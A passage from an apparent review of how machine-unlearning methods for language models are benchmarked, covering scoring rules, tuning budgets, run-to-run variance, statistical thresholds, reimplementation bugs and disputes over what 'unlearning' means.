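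For hazardous knowledge, membership inference matters little, because revealing that a model was trained on virology papers does little harm. The more important measures are how much dangerous knowledge people can get out of the model and how much other knowledge the model retains. Since guessing gives 25% accuracy on WMDP, Cai and colleagues add up three distances: biology accuracy from 25%, cybersecurity accuracy from 25%, and MMLU accuracy from its original value. Lower scores are better. RMU scored 0.101 and ROSU 0.054. The original model scored 0.577 and LLMU 0.624, so by this measure LLMU was worse than no unlearning.

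The weight a scoring rule gives to retained knowledge can still decide the winner. In Choi and colleagues' WMDP test with AdamW, GradDiff lowered biology accuracy to 29.2% and RMU lowered it to 30.8%. GradDiff also removed slightly more cybersecurity knowledge, so a rule that counted only forgetting would rank it first. But MMLU accuracy fell by 13.5 points with GradDiff and by 4.9 with RMU, so most developers would choose RMU. If attackers could get the model's weights, the scoring rule would also need to include how easily further training restores the knowledge.

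A scoring rule that leaves out membership inference is reasonable when the goal is to stop verbatim copying. A publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing a novel may not care whether an expert could work out that the novel was in the training data. Going past the reference also does no harm, provided the model still writes fluently and answers other questions. GradDiff's 0.87 is therefore more relevant to this purpose than to the other two. But TOFU's short answers about invented authors are a poor substitute for long passages of a real book, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on the text they want the model to stop copying.

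## What would count as genuine progress

A change of scoring rule can move GradDiff from last place to first, so a claim of progress has to specify what improved. Papers on new unlearning methods make four kinds of claim, often several at once:

- At an equal tuning budget, the method forgets more for the same loss of retained ability.
- It matches the baselines with less tuning or computing.
- It has a useful property that the baselines lack, such as forgetting that survives further training.
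- The work explains why some methods succeed and others fail.

A new method that only ties a well-tuned baseline doesn't offer a better trade-off, but it may still be easier to tune or its unlearning harder to reverse, and final scores don't measure either. Suppose the new method and GradDiff both score 0.70 after 50 trials each. The new method may have reached 0.69 on its third trial, when GradDiff was still at 0.50. Or an hour of further training may bring back most of what GradDiff removed but little of what the new method removed.

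### Evidence for a better trade-off

Each method needs a hyperparameter search of the same size, with ranges wide enough to include its good settings and the same rule for choosing the best run. The comparison should then hold retained ability fixed, as Wang and colleagues' calibration tries to do. Singh and colleagues instead plot forgetting against utility as the retain weight varies, so a reader can see which method produces more forgetting at a given level of utility. The result also has to hold on several benchmarks and several models, since a different method came first on each model in K-Bench.

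A method's higher score may not come from its new component. An ablation tests this by replacing that component and keeping everything else the same. For example, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations only when a gate recognizes a forget-set question. Turani and colleagues built a control that kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On the 1% TOFU task, the control got 0.13 and GUARD-IT got 0.68 on a memorization score where higher means more forgetting, with equal utility. Since both used the same gate, the difference must come from the rotation.

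This control is also a prompt baseline, which a new method should be compared with whenever the developer keeps the weights private. It was a weak baseline, because its answers still had a word overlap of 0.80 with the true ones, compared with 0.50 for GUARD-IT. The model evidently often failed to follow the instruction. A gate that returned a fixed refusal would have hidden every answer it caught. The memorization score would not reflect that, because it uses the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which chat users don't see.

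### Evidence for the other claims

To show that a method needs less tuning, researchers can plot each method's best score so far against GPU-hours, averaged over many random orderings of the trials. Yang and colleagues' mixing method supports such a claim even where it leaves the ranking unchanged. The GPU-hours should include the compute used to answer questions afterwards. GUARD-IT, for example, needs only 1 to 11 minutes of preparation on one GPU, but it runs a small extra model on every question.

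A paper that claims a special property for its method should test the baselines for that property too. Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory can undo gradient-based unlearning, and Turani and colleagues present GUARD-IT's resistance to this as an advantage. But GUARD-IT isn't the only resistant method. UNDIAL is older and, unlike GUARD-IT, changes the weights, yet it scored almost the same at 4 bits as at 8 in five of six settings.

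Tang and Khanna tested whether their added loss term, CLReg, makes forgetting last longer. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forget-set examples for 64 steps and measured how much of the lost probability returned, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding CLReg to SimNPO lowered the average recovery by 0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.032 over three seeds. The scale adjusts for how far each model had to recover, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they used the same attack on both models, at a single learning rate. A real attacker would tune the attack to each model, so a stronger test would also search for the best attack settings for each one.

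An explanation needs a prediction that could have failed. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) provides a good example, though it proposes no new method. It studies unlearning by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. Training therefore can't strengthen good answers if the model never writes any.

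They tested this idea by rewarding useful answers about the broader topic that reveal nothing about the person to be forgotten. Starting from the ordinary model, training worked for five of ten people on the smallest model, two and one on the next two sizes, and none on the largest. When they first trained the model briefly to give broader answers, it worked for all ten people at every size. Each condition had only one run, but the change from none to all ten on the largest model is too big to attribute to chance.

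### Noise between runs

Most leads in unlearning papers are much smaller than that, so it matters how much a score changes when someone repeats the same experiment. Recent papers often report this variation only for their own method. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), for example, word overlap with the true answers over three runs on TOFU averaged 0.027 on the forget set and 0.794 on the retain set, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.008. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) plots error bars for its own method on three models. But the uncertainty in a lead also depends on how much the baseline's score varies. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) is unusual in stating that its unlearning runs used one seed and that its data can't support an estimate of the variation for all the baselines.

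Baseline results can vary a little or a lot between runs with the same settings. In *The Erasure Illusion* (2025), four NPO runs with identical settings gave consistent results, but Wang and colleagues' two sets of NPO results with the same nominal settings differed by 0.11. Training length may be part of the reason. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), runs with four seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed close together for the first few steps and then drifted steadily apart. A method that unlearns for longer may therefore need more repeats.

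Repeating only the unlearning step can also miss most of the noise. An experiment on TOFU has two random stages, the initial fine-tuning and the unlearning, but researchers usually fine-tune one model and unlearn from it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated the two sources of noise by training 75 image classifiers for each task and unlearning ten times from each. With I starting models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

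(T + U/J) / I

where T is the variance between starting models and U is the variance between unlearning runs from the same model. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term.

For UNSIR, one of the image methods tested, the variance between starting models (T) averaged 38.6 and the variance between unlearning runs from the same model (U) averaged 22.9. The task was to forget a whole class of images, and the score was accuracy in percentage points. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while averaging one run from each of ten models would reduce it to 2.5. A researcher with a single starting model would see only the variation among its ten runs, and would report a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 6.4. Some methods involve no randomness and always give the same result from the same model, so they appear perfectly stable when repeated.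 But for one of these, a corrected version of SSD, accuracy on the forgotten class varied between starting models with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on language models, using the 1% TOFU task and five copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with different seeds. For gradient ascent, both model utility and forget quality spanned nearly their full range. Forget quality exaggerates the problem because it is a p-value, and p-values vary a lot even when unlearning has worked perfectly, but that doesn't explain the spread in utility. Training each extra model took about ten minutes, so researchers can easily train several at this size.

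The study by Balbastre and colleagues used one training run for each person and condition, so despite its title, it does not measure how much results vary between repeated runs. Its intervals describe the spread across ten people to be forgotten. On a 3-billion-parameter model, a reward for avoiding certain words lowered the forget score on RWKU by a median of 0.316, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.173 to 0.376. Running all 320 combinations three times would have taken about 270 GPU-hours instead of 89.

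The study does reveal a problem that more seeds would not fix, because models with similar forget scores can behave very differently. A reward for refusing lowered the same model's median forget score by 0.261, and a reward that discouraged refusals lowered it by 0.217. On separate test questions, the model rewarded for refusing refused or avoided the topic 100% of the time and leaked nothing, while the model discouraged from refusing did so 33% of the time and leaked information in 45% of its answers (all medians).

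### How large a gain must be

Comparisons between two methods are limited by the noise in the difference between their scores. Researchers can reduce this noise by starting both methods from the same trained models, because the variation they share then cancels out. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference across such pairs of runs. The table gives the smallest average gain that would be significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. The three values of s come from results already described: CLReg's gain on its main score, its effect on recovery after further training, and a rough estimate for two independent methods, each as noisy as Wang and colleagues' NPO results.

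| Pairs of runs | Multiple of s | s = 0.003 | s = 0.032 | s = 0.11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

CLReg's gain of 0.100 on the main score is far above the threshold for three pairs, and its effect of 0.101 on recovery is just above its own threshold. With noise like NPO's, a lead of 0.10 would need about ten pairs to clear the threshold. Most unlearning papers report smaller leads from a single run, so readers can't tell whether those leads are real.

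These thresholds apply after the experiment. To plan one, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate s, followed by a decision about the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, the usual formula is

n ≈ 7.85 × (s/Δ)²

With s = 0.11 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 38 pairs. When it gives only a few runs, it underestimates how many are needed. It also assumes roughly normal scores, and scores are clearly not normal when unlearning runs either work or collapse. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a test's error rates can be misleading when its assumptions don't hold.

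*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposes measuring the share of paired runs in which one method beats the other, which is better suited to such results. This measure is easy to understand, but it also needs more than a few runs. If two methods are equally good, a method chosen in advance still has a one in eight chance of winning all three comparisons in a set of three.

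None of this accounts for luck in the search for settings. If one method's search happened to find an unusually good configuration, the method will keep that advantage when the configuration is rerun with new seeds. Measuring this luck requires repeating the whole search.

### Audits in other areas of machine learning

Researchers in three other areas have tested whether published gains survive when all methods are compared under the same conditions. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared 13 losses, published between 2006 and 2019, for training a network to place similar images close together. They tuned each loss with a 50-step automated search that never used the test images, then ran the best settings ten times. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the oldest loss, the contrastive loss. Under equal conditions, accuracy was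 nearly flat across the 13 years. The contrastive loss came first on bird photographs, and the best newer losses beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products.

Those two leads are well outside the confidence intervals, so the newer losses did bring some improvement. Much of the rest of the reported improvement came from faulty baselines. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low baseline numbers to a 2016 paper that used only a fraction of the image pairs in each batch and set an important margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers copied its numbers instead of rerunning the baselines.

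In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommender methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. They ran those seven with their inventors' best settings and tried 35 settings for each simple baseline. Six of the seven often lost to the simple baselines. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

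The third audit concerned domain generalization, or training a model on some kinds of images, such as photographs, so that it also works on others, such as cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. The study tried 20 random settings per method for each test and repeated the whole process, including the search, three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and again overtook all the recent methods on the same benchmark.

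### How far the analogy holds

In all three audits, every method could be tuned for the same goal, accuracy on new images. Unlearning has two goals, forgetting and retention, so a search has to combine them in some way, and the combination can favour one method. The ranking of methods can also change with the level of retained ability, as it did for GradDiff and NPO in Wang and colleagues' tests. An audit of unlearning would therefore have to compare methods at several levels, and a tie at one level would mean less than a tie in metric learning.

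Even when methods share a single goal, whether a new one is an improvement can depend on which measure matters to the user. Mult-VAE, the one neural recommender that beat all the simple baselines, scored 0.376 on a ranking measure for Netflix data, while a tuned linear model scored 0.375. Its lead was larger on the share of relevant items in the top 50, at 0.414 to 0.400.

Domain generalization is the closest parallel because its developers can't tune on data from the domain where the model will be used, just as a developer with a real deletion request can't tune against a retrained reference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete. They call choosing settings on the test domain "oracle" selection and ask researchers to label results obtained that way. By the same standard, unlearning researchers should label results they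 get by tuning against a retrained reference.

The size of the shrinkage in domain generalization may not carry over to unlearning either. The WMDP results for RMU suggest that inflated leads are common in unlearning, but some large gains have survived an equal hyperparameter search. Yüce and colleagues found a 40-point gain on TOFU from adding a brake to GradDiff, and none of the average results in the domain generalization audit show a comparable gain. This may be because ordinary training was already a sound objective for recognizing images, whereas gradient ascent has a known defect that later methods could fix.

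### The risk of burying early ideas

New methods often start with poor settings and no good way to choose better ones, so requiring them to beat every tuned baseline at once could keep them from publication. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that incomplete methods can be useful stepping stones, and they note that their own result "does not refute prior work".

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), one of the methods they tested, trains a model to rely only on patterns that hold in every training domain. On a version of handwritten digits with misleading colours, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings on the training domains. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The tie in the first comparison hid the fact that IRM could solve much of a problem that ordinary training couldn't, but nobody had a legitimate way to find the settings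 that did it.

A careful comparison can also underrate a good method if the search over settings is too narrow. RMU came last in Wang and colleagues' study, and a strict reader might have dropped it before Yüce and colleagues found better settings for it. Methods that perform equally well can also be useful in combination. *ERM++* reports that its stronger baseline works well when combined with recent methods.

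Lenient standards also cause good ideas to be overlooked, because inflated results draw attention away from better methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods beat one neural recommender on one of the datasets they checked, even though several papers had used it as a state-of-the-art baseline. Musgrave and colleagues argue that if a gain disappears under equal tuning, a paper's explanation for that gain must be wrong too.

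A reasonable compromise is to match the evidence to the claim. An early paper could show on one small model that a new loss makes forgetting harder to reverse, report that the loss's trade-off is no better than GradDiff's, and leave the full search for later. It would need a tuned baseline and repeated runs for the relearning test. Only a paper that claims to beat ten other methods would need to run 50 trials for each of them.

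## Why new methods appear faster than consistent comparisons

Papers on unlearning appear much faster than comparisons that meet these standards. Some of the reasons are well documented, and others are plausible guesses.

### Counts of papers, methods and benchmarks

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on methods and evaluation published since 2021. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to August 2026 but gives no count of the papers screened, because the search records are incomplete.

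Copies of a public reading list on GitHub give a better idea of the growth. An undated copy, Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Large Language Model Unlearning*, has 200 entries, made up of 184 papers and 16 other items (surveys, position papers, blog posts and one code framework). A later copy, *awesome llm unlearning*, has 352 papers and the same 16 other items, with entries up to December 2025. The newest copy, Context Awesome's *awesome-llm-unlearning*, has 581 entries of all kinds. The list nearly tripled, and more than 200 of the additions came after the second copy. The first two copies both list only one framework, but this may only mean that nobody updated that category.

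These totals overstate the number of methods because the list includes evaluations of existing methods and some papers on neighbouring topics, such as training from human feedback. Even so, comparisons cover only a small share of the methods. The OpenUnlearning library had 9 methods in its preprint and 13 in the conference version by Dorna and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues ran 20 on K-Bench.

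Qiu and colleagues describe 18 unlearning benchmarks and list the papers that have used each one. The three most popular are TOFU, with 31 papers, WMDP, with 17, and MUSE, with 10, while eight of the benchmarks have none. Of the 47 papers that used at least one of the top three, 38 used only one, seven used two, and two used all three, including the paper that introduced SimNPO. Two methods chosen at random from this literature are therefore unlikely to have been tested on the same set of benchmarks.

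### The cost of a comparison

A new method can be very short to write down. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, find the layer at which the model has settled on each word of an unwanted answer. They then train the model so that its activations at that layer no longer point toward the word. The objective is

λ × (average squared cosine between activation and word) + (average change in activations on the retain set)

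where the cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Once someone has the idea, coding a loss like this takes little work compared with testing it.

The main results for TULIP cover 12 settings, made up of three models on three TOFU tasks and three models on PISTOL, a benchmark about invented contracts. Running six methods three times in each setting takes 216 unlearning runs, not counting tuning or the separate tests on WMDP. Tuning each of the five baselines with 27 trials per setting would add 1,620 runs. A complete comparison would be even larger, since 20 methods and 18 benchmarks make 360 combinations for each model, and each new benchmark requires running every method again.

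This paper is careful by the field's standards, but it still leaves gaps. Its main comparison includes GradDiff, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and LUNAR, a 2025 method that steers activations toward refusal. It omits JensUn, ATWU and CLReg, whose papers also claim improvements over the older methods. If each new method is compared mainly with the same few predecessors, researchers learn little about how the new ones compare with each other.

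The numbers in such papers are also hard to combine. Kim, Shen and colleagues report "model utility" on TOFU, but they calculate it as average word overlap with the correct answers instead of using TOFU's formula, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those that use it.

The resources that comparisons require are documented, but the claim that researchers skip comparisons for this reason is an inference. It can't be the whole explanation, because tuning a simple baseline on a 1-billion-parameter model takes only a few hours on one GPU.

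### Methods tied to their first benchmark

Researchers usually release a method with code for the benchmark they tested it on. When Dorna and colleagues began building OpenUnlearning, they found that none of the code for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP included UNDIAL. RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and NPO was formulated differently for TOFU and MUSE. The measures also differed between benchmarks. For example, TOFU's code had no version of MUSE's membership-inference test. Each benchmark also had its own code for preparing data, even where the formats were similar.

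Comparing UNDIAL with RMU on MUSE would therefore have meant rewriting the code for both methods. Two papers could also report results for "NPO" but use different formulas. This explanation is well documented because anyone can inspect the code.

### Errors in reimplemented methods

A method can change when researchers move it to a new benchmark. Yu and colleagues list ten methods whose versions in K-Bench differ noticeably from the original releases. They disclose these changes and made some of them for practical reasons. The table gives five examples.

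| Method | Inventors' release | K-Bench version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELM | Three loss terms | Two loss terms |
| REVS | Pushes a sensitive token down to about rank 90,000–100,000 | Pushes it down to about rank 30,000–45,000 |
| ReLearn | A language model writes extra training examples | Fixed templates supply them |
| ME+AP | Trains all the weights | Trains small added matrices |
| LAW | Calibrates the size of each weight edit | Keeps the initial size |

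A small change in how a method is applied can disable part of it. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which weights to train. Yu and colleagues applied it to a new LoRA adapter, which changes the model by adding the product of two small matrices. One matrix starts at zero, so the other initially has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. MemFlex therefore couldn't select any weights in the matrix with the zero gradient, which made up half of the candidates.

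Nine of the ten altered methods are among the twenty on K-Bench's leaderboard. These nine broke the agent in 13 of 27 combinations of method and model, compared with 19 of 33 for the other eleven. The changes therefore don't seem to explain why the agent broke so often, but they could have raised or lowered individual scores.

Yu and colleagues also found an error in the shared OpenUnlearning code. They fed identical model outputs into the framework's loss functions and into versions that followed the published formulas. The results matched for SimNPO, SatImp, WGA and SOUL, but for UNDIAL the relative difference was 1.08 to 1.76, depending on the model, against a tolerance of 0.00001. The test couldn't check RMU because RMU's loss depends on internal activations.

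The error was in the masking, which excludes some tokens from the loss. Each training example contains a question, an answer and padding to a standard length. Only the answer should affect the loss, so the code labels every other position −100, meaning "ignore". The UNDIAL function instead used −100 as a vocabulary index, which selected an arbitrary token near the end of the vocabulary. The function therefore trained the model to make that token less likely at every question and padding position. It also averaged the loss over all positions instead of only those in the answer.

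If an example has 100 positions and 20 of them are in the answer, the faulty average gives the answer only a fifth of its proper weight. Most of the remaining loss trains the model to keep its earlier predictions for text that should not count. At the same settings, a model trained with the faulty version would probably forget less than one trained with the published method. Searching over settings could partly correct this, but the answer's weight would still vary with the amount of padding.

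The faulty function's effect on UNDIAL's rank is unknown. UNDIAL came third of eight in OpenUnlearning's ranking, and if the faulty function produced that result, the score is for an objective that nobody had proposed. Yu and colleagues' corrected version scored highest on Llama in their repeated test of six methods, so the error could matter for a method near the top. Estimating the effect would require running both versions under the same conditions.

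An error in shared code can also make a wrong result look well confirmed, since every group that uses the code gets the same result. Errors probably hurt baselines more often than new methods, because researchers have more reason to look for a bug when their own method does badly than when a baseline does. This is conjecture, and K-Bench can't test it because Yu and colleagues did not enter a method of their own.

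Using the inventors' code doesn't avoid every problem. The released code for LLMU and SKU was written for models that use different tokens for padding and for the end of a text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the same token for both, so Yu and colleagues had to adapt the code to restore the loss its inventors described. Even correct code may not reproduce a published result. Their SimNPO loss matched the formula, but in two reference tests on TOFU they got forget-set scores of 0.52 and 0.57 instead of the published 0.00001 and 0.0003. The release did not include the settings used for the published results, so they could not tell what caused the difference.

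### One word for several tasks

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that many of these methods have different goals. They would keep the word for one task, which is bringing a model close to the retrained reference for a precisely specified forget set. Because training involves randomness, they compare two distributions of possible models:

distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

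where τ is the largest acceptable difference and researchers can choose how to measure the distance.

They sort other common uses of "unlearning" into five groups: making certain outputs unlikely, as NPO does; scrambling internal activations, as RMU does; editing facts; training refusals; and filtering or altering text while the model runs. They consider these methods useful but want researchers to name and test them differently. *SoK* (2025) similarly sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues for separating the two terms in its title.

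The dispute matters for benchmarks because the same behaviour can be a success at one task and a failure at another. Suppose a company trained a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning without permission, and this made the model better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without that data would lose the improvement, so successful deletion would have to remove it too. But that loss would count as damage on a benchmark of general ability. Conversely, if a fact also appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model would still produce it, so a correct deletion leaves it in place even though the answer would count as a leak on a test for disclosure.

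The main benchmarks differ in whether they compare the model with a retrained reference. TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy score measure closeness to that reference, but lower is better on MUSE's scores for copying and factual knowledge. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference and test only whether the model's answers on the unwanted topic get worse. Researchers can also change the task while using the same benchmark. Yoon, Jun and No cite papers that use TOFU without its retrained reference and instead count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

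Yoon, Jun and No accept that retraining is often too expensive, and in that case they want a paper to name the best available substitute for it. They also accept that withholding information is often enough, and they want a paper that does this to describe it as the goal. They would allow "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning", if each qualifier has its own standard of evidence.

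The word "unlearning" also affects the counts of papers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) found papers by searching databases for "unlearn" together with terms for language models. Such a search can find a refusal-training paper that calls its method unlearning and miss a similar one that calls it safety training. Some of the apparent growth in unlearning methods may therefore come from wider use of the label, although nobody has measured how much.

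Researchers can use the same models, data and code to test methods with different purposes, and report separate results for deletion, suppression and refusal. The differences in purpose are a good reason not to put every method in one ranking, but they can't explain the lack of consistent comparisons between methods with the same purpose, such as NPO and SimNPO.

### Rewards for novelty

Researchers often suspect that conferences prefer new methods to careful comparisons. All twenty methods on K-Bench's leaderboard appeared at conferences, six in 2024 and fourteen in 2025, and conference papers made up 41 of the 70 sources reviewed in *Unlearning Imperative* (2025). These figures fit the suspicion but don't establish it, because they don't show how often conferences reject comparisons.

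There is also evidence against the idea that reviewers prefer new methods. ICLR published Wang and colleagues' comparison of older methods, NeurIPS published OpenUnlearning, and ICML published the paper by Yoon, Jun and No. Testing the idea would require acceptance rates for method papers and comparison papers of similar quality, and without them it remains conjecture. Even if reviewers had no preference, the same pattern could arise because a group can finish several small method papers in the time that one broad comparison takes.

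### What shared code and a competition have changed

OpenUnlearning has removed much of the need to rewrite methods. It combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one system with 16 measures, so a researcher can run MUSE's privacy test on TOFU or change the unlearning method with a short configuration file. Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 trained models, which other groups had downloaded over 20,000 times when the preprint appeared in 2025. The original TOFU and MUSE projects now direct users to this code, and outside researchers have added methods. Sharing the code also made errors easier to find. For example, Yu and colleagues could check the UNDIAL function directly.

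The library doesn't ensure that people tune methods equally or choose the same scores. In their NeurIPS slides, Dorna and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on experimental design and tuning. The library also still lacks most methods. Yu and colleagues used it for six of their twenty methods, and had to implement one of those six, SOUL, themselves because their version of the library did not include it.

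The SemEval-2025 competition reduced the problem of neglected baselines, because each team had a reason to tune its entry well. But it ranked whole submissions, so it could not isolate the effect of the loss function.

The competition also did not immediately give later papers a common test. Qiu and colleagues list it as the only user of its benchmark, LUME, as of October 2025. Yu and colleagues have since used LUME's records to check K-Bench's results on realistic personal data, but only for methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.
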